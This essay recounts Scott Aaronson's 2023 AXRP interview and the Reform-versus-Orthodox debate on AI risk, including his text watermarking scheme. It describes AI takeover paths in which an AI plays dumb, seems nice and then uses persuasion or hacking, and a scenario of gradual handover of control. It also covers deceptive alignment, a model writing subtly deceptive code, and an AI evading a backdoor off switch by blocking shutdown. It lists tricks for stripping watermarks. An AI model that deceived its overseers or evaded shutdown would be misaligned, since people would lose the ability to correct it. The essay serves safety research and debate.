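# Scott Aaronson's 2023 AXRP interview on "Reform" AI alignment and the probability of AI doom

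## Aaronson at OpenAI and his eight differences between Orthodox and Reform

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, called his position on the dangers of artificial intelligence "Reform" AI alignment. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. He contrasted his position with an "Orthodox" one, which he identified with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky co-founded. In April 2023, Aaronson defended the Reform position in a long interview with Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, on Filan's podcast AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast).

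Aaronson had known of Yudkowsky's circle since about 2005 but kept his distance, because he saw nothing useful that anyone could do yet about a future superintelligence. He changed his mind because of the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. In June 2022, he took a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, which had built both, as he announced in *OpenAI!*. By May 2024, when he wrote *Openness on OpenAI*, the leave had grown to two years.

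In the debate, FOOM means a very fast jump from harmless-looking AI to AI able to overpower humanity. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People define doom differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

Aaronson introduced the labels in *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 post on his blog. He was responding to the charge that worry about AI is a modern religion. He joked that if it is one, it has grown large enough to have a Reform branch, and he placed a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies in that branch. He then listed eight differences in doctrine between the Orthodox and Reform branches.

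The most thorough answer came in the comments from Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who held most of the Orthodox views. He found four of the contrasts a little lopsided but basically right: how AI risk relates to other risks, misuse, research with existing systems and public outreach. He called the other four unfair: the speed of onset, the power of intelligence, drastic unilateral action and mainstream science. Aaronson thought the corrections were quibbles and that he and Kokotajlo agreed on where the two sides differed. Their exchange is more useful than the original list because each man put numbers on claims the list had left vague.

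### Which risks matter

In Aaronson's account, Orthodox thinkers expect a few elite engineers to settle humanity's fate over the next decade or two. On this view, climate change, war and the state of American democracy matter only through their effect on those engineers. Reform thinkers see AI as one of several civilizational risks that affect each other. For instance, an invasion of Taiwan might change which world power gets the advanced chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Aaronson told Filan that AI might also affect the risk of war, because American limits on chip sales to China, which stem partly from worry about AI, might make China more aggressive towards Taiwan.

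The camps also differ over where the danger comes from. The Orthodox fear a misaligned AI that deceives people while pursuing some strange goal of its own. Reform thinkers accept that this could happen, but they worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon, and they expect that danger to arrive much sooner.

Kokotajlo accepted both descriptions and argued that the Orthodox side was correct. He wrote that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the other risks are large in absolute terms but small compared with misaligned AI. He also wrote that the outcome will depend on how perhaps a thousand engineers train and deploy their systems. He thought AI that could destroy the world with human help would come about a year before AI that could do it alone, and he gave roughly a 5% chance that people would use it to destroy the world in that year. Aaronson guessed that the gap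 would be "decades".

The difference between a year and decades depends largely on Aaronson's view of physical bottlenecks. He wrote that he expected AI's poor interfaces with the physical world to limit it severely for at least the next century. An AI that wanted everyone dead would have to work mostly through channels people already know about, such as pandemics, nuclear weapons and runaway climate change. It might persuade people to make those dangers worse, but existing knowledge of how to guard against them would still help. He therefore thought Kokotajlo's invitation to "crunch the numbers" presupposed the Orthodox conclusion.

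Kokotajlo read Aaronson's century as a forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive, and replied that on that timeline the Reform position would be right on almost every point. That reading seems hasty, because the century concerned AI's ability to act in the physical world, and an AI could surpass people at thinking long before it could run a factory. In the same thread, Aaronson asked a sceptical physicist, Mark Srednicki, to consider what would follow once language models could all but replace theoretical physicists. He also said one lesson of recent years was that intellectual work had turned out to be far easier to automate than robust physical action.

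AI's ability to act in the physical world may not lag by decades. Zack Davis, another commenter, asked how well anyone in 1922 would have predicted the limits of machinery in 2022. The claim that AI will need human accomplices for decades depends on the estimated length of that lag, for which Aaronson offered no argument.

### Speed of onset

In Aaronson's list, the Orthodox worry most about FOOM, in which an AI goes from innocuous to murderous within hours or days. Reform thinkers worry most about a "slow-moving trainwreck" like climate change, where informed people see the disaster coming decades ahead but can't line up everyone's incentives to prevent it.

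Kokotajlo objected that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of periods as long as six months, and said that he himself expected a few months to a few years. Aaronson remembered Yudkowsky's earlier writings describing hours or days, and asked whether someone could find the passage. He proposed counting a transition of one year or less as FOOM, one of a decade or more as the opposite, and anything between as indeterminate. Aaronson placed himself firmly at the slow end. Kokotajlo, who had built models of the transition, was pretty confident that it would take less than a decade and thought it could easily take less than a year. He added that he would be a Reformist if he were confident it would take more than a decade.

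Kokotajlo's complaint about the wording was fair, but correcting the wording didn't resolve the disagreement. Six months is much longer than six hours, yet both fall on the same side of the line Aaronson drew.

Some readers thought everything else on the list followed from this one point. A commenter called ultimaniacy argued that a sudden jump leaves no room for trial and error, because everyone dies if the first system of that kind is unsafe. Without the jump, on this view, AI is one of many technologies whose dangers are hard to predict, and ordinary engineering methods apply. Aaronson told Filan that if AI went in a single step from harmless systems to ones secretly plotting against humanity, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that "it sounds like we're doomed."

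He rejected the premise, but the reasons he gave in the thread were thin. When asked whether his view came from his background in computational complexity (the study of how hard problems are for computers), he said not really. He had a general intuition that nobody could forecast the whole future of civilization from one technical advance while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the world, and he knew of no case where anyone had. That is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of FOOM, but it gives much less support to a confident prediction of a slow transition, which is also a forecast about one technology.

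A slow transition might not be safe either. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, sketched a scenario in which people gradually put AI in charge of everything because it does the work better and more cheaply. Accidents happen, but the fixes are easy to find because systems that cannot yet overpower people have an incentive to cooperate. People forget the accidents, and economic pressure keeps the process moving. By the end, humanity faces an AI civilization that already controls the machinery people depend on to live. Aaronson's slow trainwreck has a similar pace and similarly bad incentives, but the two scenarios differ in who does the harm at the end, and Kosoy's doesn't require a malicious human.

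### What intelligence can do by itself

Aaronson called the Orthodox "maximalists" about unaided superintelligence. In his example, an AI messages a laboratory over the internet, tricks it into making tiny self-reproducing machines and uses them to take over the world. Reform thinkers believe that "here just like in high school" there are limits to what pure intelligence can do. They think even a hostile AI would need a stable power source, robust interfaces to the physical world and probably human allies before it posed much of an existential threat.

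Kokotajlo answered that an AI would of course need things like factories and power, but that the Orthodox claim is that a sufficiently smart system could get them fairly easily, for example by playing dumb, seeming nice and then using persuasion or hacking. He suspected that the real crux was how hard it would be for an AI to win human allies. Aaronson replied that he knew the Orthodox accepted the need for these things, but that he saw "tremendous difficulties" where Yudkowsky's stories had a single easy step. Kokotajlo expected people to hand over control of them readily. He also compared the physical world to a video game whose record times look unbeatable until a player finds an unknown flaw in the game's physics.

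Kosoy raised a different objection to the high-school comparison. She wrote that it relies on an everyday picture of intelligence as something nerds have, when charisma is also a product of the mind. In her view, an AI need not copy one human personality type, and a single system could combine the gifts of a brilliant scientist, a charismatic politician, a shrewd businessman and a military strategist.

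Aaronson answered another reader who had made the same point by asking why winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, do not rule the world. If the richest and most powerful people count as more intelligent simply because their talents also reside in their brains, he argued, then "intelligence" means the ability to get wealth and power, and the separate word is unnecessary. Kosoy replied that in discussions of AI risk the word had always meant something close to that, namely the cognitive ability to attain one's goals, whatever they are, under uncertainty.

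In his closing comments, Aaronson denied that he had confused two senses of a word, which he believed were connected. Orthodox thinkers, he said, find it incredible that a superhuman AI would take orders from people far less intelligent than itself, yet companies and governments are full of subordinates who are smarter than their bosses. Those who rise seem to have some other ability, something like convincing a large faction that they share its values, and a lack of intelligence sometimes helps with that.

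Kosoy said this was not the Orthodox intuition at all. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal. It turns people into paperclips because its search for plans found one that yields many paperclips, not because it resents taking orders. She added that the ability to win a faction's trust is itself largely the result of some cognitive process.

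Kosoy has the stronger argument about the word "intelligence". If a system can learn to win trust, it doesn't matter whether that skill is called intelligence, and the mathematicians example proves little, since most of them presumably never tried to rule anything. But Aaronson's point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on that example. A system with every mental ability on Kosoy's list would still need time and equipment to build a factory, unless someone gave it one. The argument therefore returns to Kokotajlo's question about human allies, on which neither side had much evidence.

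Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist and a friend of Aaronson's, had meanwhile worked out a more careful case for the limits of intelligence with Ben Edelman. Their essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, appeared that same month, and in it they placed themselves in the Reform camp. Aaronson had written his post independently of the essay, and he added a link to it in his post after Barak told him of the coincidence.

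Barak and Edelman divide tasks by how soon anyone can judge the result. People can judge a program or a bridge design right away, but a strategy for a company or a country only over years. Because people will have AI for the first kind of task, the contest that matters is between a scheming AI with long-term goals and people with powerful short-term AI. Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if, in several key domains, all the powerful AIs had long-term goals, not just some of them.

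They doubt this because the world is chaotic. An elaborate weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a crude one but next month's only slightly better, and they expect the same of strategy. As evidence, they cite the Swedish army's entrance examinations, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. They reason that if raw information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above the mean.

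The essay relies too heavily on the Swedish figures. One reader of its LessWrong version pointed out that if any trait besides intelligence helps people become executives, selection for that trait lowers executives' average score, even if more intelligence is an advantage at every level. Kosoy disputed the appeal to chaos, arguing that economic growth and technical progress have continued over long periods without settling into a steady state, so a planner who accumulates resources is in a different position from a weather forecaster. The authors answered that such trends are the predictable part of the future, that simple rules capture them about as well as complicated ones, and that the rest is noise.

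Their essay still improves on the high-school analogy because it specifies what kind of advantage should shrink and under what conditions. It offers little argument against Kosoy's gradual handover, in which the AI does not need a superior long-range plan because people give it control one useful task at a time.

### Research, the public and mainstream science

Aaronson described the Orthodox as having little interest in safety research on the AI systems of the day, whose dangers they considered trivial, while Reform thinkers valued such research as one of the only sources of feedback from reality. Kokotajlo did not dispute this description, but Kosoy objected that Yudkowsky had commented favourably on experimental work at Anthropic, an AI company, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and that MIRI had its own project on training language models.

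The remaining three contrasts concern how to act. According to Aaronson, the Orthodox think that most people cannot understand the issue and that someone will have to save them in spite of themselves. Reform thinkers see winning broad public support for their AI policy as almost a moral duty in itself. Kokotajlo asked whether he meant that literally, even if outreach were likely to doom the world. Aaronson conceded that experts should act unilaterally if that were truly the only way to save the world. But if he ever believed he was in that situation, he would first remind himself "about 500 times" that he was running on corrupted hardware. Yudkowsky used the phrase "corrupted hardware" to warn about how easily people talk themselves into breaking rules for the greater good. It was in the news that month because of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

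Kokotajlo agreed and concluded that he and Yudkowsky were both Reform on this matter. He also asked pointedly whether Aaronson had sought the public's approval before he started designing OpenAI's watermark, a hidden statistical signal in AI-generated text that a holder of the key can detect. Kokotajlo thought Reform thinkers should not claim to speak for public opinion until someone had run some polls.

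Aaronson told Filan that Orthodox researchers' emphasis on secrecy was one of the things that had kept him away from them for so long. He said that secrecy lets wrong assumptions persist, and that the public will not accept a private club that decides the future for them. He allowed that some AI project might eventually have to become secret, as the Manhattan Project did, but he wanted to put that off for as long as possible.

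In Orthodox usage, a "pivotal act" is a drastic step that prevents anyone from ever building a misaligned AI, such as using an aligned one to run a worldwide surveillance regime. Aaronson wrote that Reform thinkers worry more about such an act causing the calamity it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo replied that the Orthodox worry about that too, but expect that without such an act somebody will build the misaligned AI. He noted that governments already do a kind of surveillance when they search for secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes and press the culprits to stop. But he thought the term had done more harm than good and wanted people to drop it. Aaronson also found it unhelpful, because nobody knew what a useful pivotal act would consist of.

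They also disagreed about mainstream science. Aaronson had written that the Orthodox feel a need to repudiate its norms as too slow. Kokotajlo said they would love to have mainstream scientists on board and only doubted that the scientists would act in time. He accepted the word "repudiate" if it meant sending results straight to the AI companies without waiting for a journal, and saw that as a disagreement about strategy. Aaronson wanted safety research that the wider scientific community could recognize as correct, original and interesting. He compared science to a blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin. Anyone may add a block, he said, but groups that split off to start their own chain have a poor record. Kokotajlo, a former graduate student, cited the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not hold up when others repeat the work. He thought people could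 do good research outside universities and bring it in later.

### Two camps or several disagreements

People also argued about the names on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and on the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement. Critics said that the names invited factional conflict. They objected that "Orthodox" suggests conformity and "Reform" suggests repairing something defective, and that Aaronson had placed himself in the more flattering camp in the same post that invented it. Connor Flexman, who leaned Reform on many of the points, made a similar complaint in a comment on the post. He wrote that it made the Orthodox views sound overconfident and elitist, and that people would find it harder to hold them without facing moral criticism.

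Defenders argued that the post gives a more accurate picture to outsiders who think everyone worried about AI believes the same thing, because it shows them there are at least two schools. Insiders who agree with each side on some points, they argued, will see for themselves that the division is too simple. One sceptic on the EA Forum agreed that the views correlate, and for sensible reasons, but feared that naming two camps would draw people towards the nearer one while the field was still young and had ideas to explore.

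Nobody in these discussions had survey data, but two readers scored themselves against the list. One, commenting on Aaronson's post, sided with Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. The other, on the EA Forum, sided with one camp on six points and the other on two. Two volunteers are weak evidence, though mixed scores are what one would expect if the eight questions were partly independent.

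Kokotajlo's replies are better evidence, because he said what would change his mind. He would join the Reform side on misuse if he expected superhuman AI to be decades away, and on the speed of onset if he expected the transition to last more than ten years. His disagreement on these two points therefore comes from his forecasts rather than a separate creed. Such forecasts also largely explain why people who hold one Orthodox view tend to hold the others. Someone who expects little time, and a sudden change at the end of it, has reason to discount other risks, to doubt that journals or voters can react soon enough, and to consider desperate measures.

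Other items on the list don't depend on when someone expects powerful AI. A person could expect FOOM within ten years and still think secrecy is corrupting, or expect a slow century and have no faith in academic journals. How far a clever machine can get without human help is also a separate question, and Kosoy's handover shows that a person can worry about misaligned AI without assuming either a sudden jump or strategic genius. The labels are best taken as names for two common bundles of answers. They give a rough idea of someone's views but are little help in predicting what would change that person's mind.

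Aaronson soon used the name more loosely. *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), his slides for a May 2023 talk in Montenegro, placed the term between AI ethics, which he described as worried about dystopia, and AI alignment, which he described as worried about paperclips. The slides reduced the doctrine to one piece of advice: "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!"

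## The interview's case for safety research on existing AI systems

Aaronson began the interview by telling Filan that he had little hope of predicting what AI would do to civilization over a century, because after 25 years in quantum computing he still could not predict what people would discover in that small field a few years ahead. In his view, scientists have mostly made progress by looking a short way ahead, at problems they can already see how to attack, and even the most important problem in the world may give them nothing to work on.

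### A theory or data

Aaronson's criterion for whether a field is ready for work was that its researchers have a clear mathematical theory, experiments, or data. Any of these gives them an external check that shows when they are wrong and need to try another path.

Theorists in quantum computing could make progress for decades before anyone built a machine large enough to interest them, because physicists had the basic equation in 1926 and computer scientists had worked out the mathematics of a quantum computer by the 1990s. By contrast, researchers in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had almost no theory of why it worked, but they could try things on an enormous scale and keep what succeeded.

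Aaronson said that AI alignment had spent decades without either experiments or a mathematical theory to guide it. He compared the reasoning he had seen at MIRI to theology. He didn't mean this as an insult, because theology is the traditional name for reasoning about a being far more intelligent and powerful than oneself.

His other example of a field without theory or data was string theory. String theorists have no experiments that bear directly on their questions and no full definition of the theory. Filan objected that they do have some rigorous mathematics, enough to fill a textbook. Aaronson agreed, and said they got that far by breaking off small pieces of the unknown theory that they could define and study separately. He thought anyone else in that position should do the same.

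Language models gave alignment researchers data. Aaronson expected students to cheat with GPT and governments and companies to produce propaganda with it, though he did not think it was about to destroy the world. Researchers could now see which defences against such misuse worked. They still had no mathematical theory, but they could propose rough theories and drop those that did not help make GPT safer.

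Aaronson found it ironic that he and Yudkowsky had "literally switched positions". Yudkowsky had spent decades urging every capable person to work on AI safety while Aaronson kept away. Now Aaronson said the subject was getting interesting, just as Yudkowsky was saying humanity was doomed. Filan pointed out that Yudkowsky's phrase "die with dignity" still meant trying to solve the problem. Aaronson accepted that, since by Yudkowsky's reckoning it is worth raising the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002%. But he thought many people who heard the message would simply give up.

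The criterion is a sensible way for a scientist to choose a year's work, but it doesn't establish that the work will reduce the risk of extinction. Filan asked what stopping students from cheating had to do with matters of cosmic concern. Aaronson replied that if nobody could stop GPT from giving out bomb-making advice, nobody was likely to align a superhuman intelligence either. He also compared this work to research on P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have settled many smaller questions that, as far as he could tell, have to be settled before the main one can be. They seem to be on the right path, although nobody knows how long it is.

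The comparison with P versus NP is too favorable to alignment research, because a theorem stays true however hard the remaining questions are, while a safety method that works on a weak model may fail on a stronger one. Aaronson answered that if present systems lead continuously to dangerous ones, then today's safeguards should also lead to the ones people will need later. If there is no such continuity, he argued, there may be less to worry about. That last point is doubtful, because a sudden jump could also mean that a dangerous system arrives with little warning, which is what the Orthodox fear.

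### Deception in small steps

Filan told Aaronson that sceptics of research on existing systems think the frightening problems appear in a different kind of system. Such a system might be clever enough to anticipate what its overseers are trying to do and deceive them, or it might do work that people can't easily evaluate.

Aaronson conceded that a sudden jump would leave humanity doomed, but he found another scenario more plausible and more productive to work on. In that scenario, the ability to deceive grows gradually, like every other ability people had observed in AI. Before any system plots a single decisive move, other systems try to deceive people and do it badly, or fool one person and fail with the next.

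In Aaronson's main example, someone had asked GPT to write a program that sorted numbers but treated the number five differently, in a way that a person inspecting the code would not notice. GPT wrote a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson said this deception was at about the level of a preschool child, and that researchers could now think about how to handle an AI that deceived as well as a child in elementary school.

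He supported the forecast by pointing to AI's progress in mathematics. Early versions of GPT struggled with the most basic problems. By early 2023 the models could do many high-school word problems but still had trouble at college level. Their mistakes, including unjustified steps stated with confidence, reminded him of those in exams he had marked. He expected that people would be able to watch AI learn to deceive in the same way.

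In a slightly more advanced example, Filan had asked Anthropic's chatbot for a speech by a New Zealand defence minister who was secretly a spy for an invading Australia. The first version simply urged submission. When he asked for more subtlety, the chatbot had the minister advise citizens to leave matters to the authorities. Aaronson replied that GPT was a great improv artist that would play any part, but that it had no actual desire to help Australia.

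That reply exposes a weakness in his evidence. The sorting program and the speech show how well a model could deceive when a person asked it to. They don't show when a model might start deceiving for its own reasons, or whether its first attempts would be clumsy enough to catch. A model could become skilled at deception by playing parts on request and only later develop a motive to use that skill.

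Aaronson expected AI's motives to become a practical issue because people would want AI to run errands for them, such as sending an email and acting on the reply. Such agents would be more dangerous, but they would also let researchers see what deception by an agent looks like and which defences work. He compared AI development to turning the handle of an old shower that stays freezing at first. Someone who turns it too fast gets scalded, but they have to feel some heat to learn how far to turn it.

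The comparison assumes there is warm water between cold and scalding, but Aaronson said later in the interview that some abilities of existing models had appeared abruptly at a certain scale. Filan, summing up Aaronson's case, observed that it also requires people to notice the early failures and fix them in time. Aaronson answered that he was not recommending complacency and was working on the problem himself. He gave no specific answer to the other half of the challenge, about work that people can't evaluate.

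### Watermarking as a problem with an answer

Aaronson chose to work on one part of the problem, how to tell whether GPT wrote a text. Students who cheat, propagandists and impersonators all need to hide GPT's involvement, so a reliable test would hinder them. OpenAI could search a log of everything GPT had written, but a clever user might exploit the searches to learn what other people had asked for. It could also train a program to recognize AI writing, but the programs of that time wrongly labeled parts of Shakespeare and the Bible as machine-written, and detection would get harder as models came to write more like people.

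Aaronson chose instead to change how GPT picks its words. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability p_i to every possible next token i, and software ordinarily draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom function that uses a secret key, and its output looks random to anyone without the key. The function turns each candidate token and the four tokens before it into a number r_i between 0 and 1, and the software chooses the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i).

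Suppose there are three candidates:

| Token | p_i | r_i | r_i^(1/p_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

The software chooses the second token. A small p_i means a large exponent, which pushes the value towards zero unless r_i is very close to 1, so the software seldom chooses unlikely tokens.

Each token i wins with probability exactly p_i. If r_i is uniformly random, the chance that r_i^(1/p_i) falls below x is x^(p_i). The chance that every other token also falls below x is x^(1−p_i), because the probabilities add up to 1. The chance that token i wins is therefore the integral from 0 to 1 of p_i · x^(p_i−1) · x^(1−p_i), which is p_i. A reader without the key can't distinguish the text from what GPT would have produced anyway, and the text's quality doesn't suffer.

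The scheme makes outputs somewhat less varied. With the key fixed, the same context always leads to the same token, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) note in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that identical prompts tend to yield identical outputs. Aaronson told Filan that he could mix in ordinary random choices, which would weaken the watermark.

Someone checking a text usually doesn't know the prompt that produced it, so they can't recover the probabilities. But anyone with the key can recompute r for each token from the text alone. Aaronson's detection score is the sum of log(1/(1−r)) over all the tokens. In ordinary text, the r values are uniform and each token adds 1 on average. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high r values, so they add more. The second token in the example adds log(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

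How much the average rises depends on how predictable the token was. A token that was certain to come next adds 1 on average and carries no signal, while one chosen from two equally likely tokens adds 1.5 on average. A passage of 200 such choices would score about 300 with the watermark. Without it, the passage would score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14.

Real text has fewer choices between equally likely words. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%, and a list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves almost no room for a signal. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the signal grows as log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable error rate and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the number of tokens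 needed, while cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles it.

This met his criterion well because he could prove statements about the software around GPT without understanding GPT's inner workings. When Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, they could also see that it worked.

They could also see where the watermark failed. The score survives light editing because it is a sum over short runs of tokens, and a changed word spoils only the runs that contain it. But the runs are five tokens long, so replacing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves fewer than a quarter of the runs intact. Shorter runs would survive more editing, but the watermark would favour particular words so consistently that readers might notice.

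Aaronson had no defence against a student who evaded the watermark by having GPT write an essay in French and running it through a translator, or by having a weaker model paraphrase GPT's essay. His slides from Montenegro add a cruder trick, asking for an essay with "pineapple" between every two words and then deleting that word. To counter this, he suggested refusing such requests, or having GPT find the intended essay inside the output and watermark that.

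OpenAI held back its text watermark while its staff disagreed about releasing it, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by the Columbia Journalism Review. In 2024 the company called evading the watermark "trivial", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). In October 2026, in response to the EU's AI Act, it announced a different watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). This watermark keeps some randomness in the choice of words, and its detector adds up scores of the same form as Aaronson's. The detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false alarms, but detection can drop to 17% when someone changes a quarter of the words, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

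### Openness and the nuclear objection

Aaronson distrusts secrecy, but watermarking depends on a secret key. If OpenAI published the key, anyone could check a text, but cheats could also keep editing their text until the detector no longer flagged it. Filan added that a rival company could watermark its own vile output and blame OpenAI. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which a public key detects the watermark and a private key inserts it, but he didn't know how to build one.

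Aaronson complained that secrecy lets wrong assumptions persist. This follows from his criterion for science, since other people's scrutiny is an external check. In the slides, he also argued that a "Manhattan Project" usually succeeds only when its members know exactly what they want to build and why, and in alignment nobody did. He also thought early publicity gave people time to prepare. If tools like GPT were going to exist, he preferred that governments and schools find out what the tools could do before stronger ones arrived.

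Some critics attacked OpenAI for hiding its training data and methods, while Yudkowsky thought it had been far too open and had set off a race by drawing other companies in.

Filan saw a tension in Aaronson's position. Open research lets the public make informed demands, but no democracy could govern nuclear weapons if everybody could make one. He asked at what point OpenAI should stop publishing.

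Aaronson thought that general worry about speeding up AI, without "a clear line to someone actually being in danger", was too weak a reason to hold back, because if OpenAI did, Google, Facebook or the Chinese government would go ahead. He cited OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which blocked requests for pornography or violence. Within two or three months, Stable Diffusion offered similar abilities without the restrictions.

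That is a reason to doubt that restraint by one company would work, but it doesn't answer the nuclear objection. By the time it is clear how the work could harm someone, the dangerous knowledge may already be public, and nobody can withdraw it. Aaronson accepted that his own safeguards faced a similar problem. He hoped that the huge cost of training would leave the best models with perhaps three companies, which the public could persuade to use watermarks. But he expected that by 2027 people would be running models as good as those of 2023 or 2024 on their own computers, without safeguards.

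Aaronson was willing to accept the offensive images and fake pornography that would follow, because he thought the alternative was an authoritarian crackdown on what people did with their own machines. Once AI got someone killed, he thought tighter restrictions would be justified and politically possible. He acknowledged that this makes sense only if the first serious harms fall far short of destroying civilization. His policies on publication and research therefore both depend on events unfolding gradually.

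### Systems nobody can test twice

The transcript drew no comments on Filan's *AXRP* page at the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. One critic who had heard Aaronson give the same criterion in a talk accepted it but drew the opposite conclusion. The critic argued that nobody can experiment more than once with a superhuman agent able to take over, so the only option left is a rigorous mathematical theory of such agents. The critic's example was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to describe how an agent could reason well about a world too complicated for it to represent exactly. The critic did not expect that programme to succeed in time, but thought that if there were a hundred like it, some would. The critic retracted the comment after Aaronson replied by email.

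The argument deserves attention anyway, because Aaronson had conceded most of its premise. Experiments on weak systems are informative about strong ones only if the two are sufficiently alike, and he agreed that they would not be after a sudden jump. But the critic was too hopeful in supposing that theorists mainly needed to start working on the problem. OpenAI had hired Aaronson, a theorist, to look for theory, and he got stuck.

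OpenAI had recruited Aaronson partly by citing IP = PSPACE, a theorem from 1990. It implies that if White has a forced win in chess, an all-powerful alien could convince a person with limited computing power of this by answering a series of well-chosen questions. The person wouldn't need to trust the alien, because false answers would almost certainly fail the checks. A similar method for AI would help with a problem Filan had raised, which is that people can't evaluate some of the work AI does. Aaronson could never make the idea more than an analogy. The proof works because "White has a forced win" is a precise mathematical statement, and nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to love humanity.

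He had similar doubts about the work of his former student Paul Christiano, who was trying to formalize what it means to explain something, in the hope of making AI systems explain their outputs. Aaronson admired the project and pointed out that mathematicians of the 1700s would have thought it equally hopeless to formalize proof, but later mathematicians did it. He saw a weaker connection to alignment than Christiano did, though, and thought the results might also make AI more capable.

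Aaronson's slides include one theoretical problem close to the Orthodox fear. He restated the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "grue" as meaning green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so those observations alone cannot settle whether emeralds are green or grue. Aaronson presented this as a much simpler relative of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until it no longer needs to. He suspected that the solution lay in a preference for sparse explanations, which the design and training of neural networks partly enforce. This suggests he did not think more data would be enough.

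A second idea came from cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how to hide a backdoor, a secret input that triggers strange behaviour, in certain simple neural networks. To find it, even someone who can inspect the whole network would have to solve a problem that computer scientists believe is very hard. They saw this as a danger, but Aaronson wondered whether people could use it to build an off switch that a powerful AI could not find and remove. He himself pointed out two possible countermeasures. The AI could train a successor without the backdoor, though it would then have to align the successor with its own goals, or it could block any shutdown command before carrying it out.

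Parts of the interview also support a harsher judgement of the companies. Aaronson had weekly calls with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. When Aaronson reported progress on watermarking, Sutskever would encourage him and then ask for the complexity-theoretic definition of goodness. Aaronson told this as a joke about how far watermarking was from the much larger problem Sutskever raised. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who shares many of the Orthodox fears, took a 2024 interview with Aaronson as evidence that the safety work at AI companies was inadequate. One visiting theorist's account is limited evidence about a whole company, but it shows that OpenAI was building stronger models while its chief scientist was still looking for a definition of what they should aim at.

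In his slides, Aaronson replied to such critics that even if Yudkowsky were right, researchers might as well pursue the problems they could make progress on, and he asked what the better agenda was. That is a good defence of a scientist's choice of what to study. But a company that also decides how fast to build the next model could slow down until the research catches up.

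## The 2% estimate, what it measured and the arguments for it

Filan began the interview by asking whether Aaronson expected AI to cause an existential catastrophe, or play an important part in one, soon. Aaronson declined to forecast, and he gave no probability of doom anywhere in the conversation. He said that people who ask him when AI will take over just want a number, and that he tells them he would be a billionaire investor instead of a professor if he were good at that sort of thing.

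The 2% that people attach to his name comes from his blog, where he put numbers on several different things over 13 months:

| Date | What the number referred to | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Human extinction within a century, from any cause | At least 1/6 |
| February 2023 | The risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions | Up to 2% |
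| March 2023 | The generative AI race playing a central causal role in human extinction | About 2% |
| December 2023 | A catastrophe like the paperclip maximizer | About 2% |

### How the number changed its meaning

In November 2022, a reader asked Aaronson for his odds that AI would wipe out humanity by the end of the century. He instead gave odds of extinction from all causes, agreeing with the philosopher Toby Ord that they were at least one in six. He said that if humanity did die out, AI would more likely than not have played a role, because it would soon play a role in everything. Together, these statements imply a chance of more than one in twelve, or over 8%, that humanity goes extinct with AI involved. He thought people misusing AI were far more likely to cause this than a paperclip maximizer.

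The 2% figure first appeared in February 2023 in Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, where he imagined what science might learn from later models, such as what came before the Big Bang. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02.

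A Faust parameter is the level of risk a person will tolerate, but readers took Aaronson's for a forecast. A commenter called him inconsistent because nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 30%. A person can have a low Faust parameter and a high estimate of doom without contradiction, but they would have to oppose the technology. Aaronson was inconsistent only if he shared the commenter's estimate, and he had not yet given his own.

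Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, then asked him why he believed the risk was only 2%. Aaronson pointed out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023) that he had never said so, but he then gave a 2% probability that the generative AI race would play "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". He gave a similar or perhaps higher probability that the race would play a central role in saving humanity, and concluded that AI research should go ahead with extreme caution. When a reader asked what extreme caution meant, he said that Yudkowsky might call it reckless abandon and that he hoped Paul Christiano would call it regular caution.

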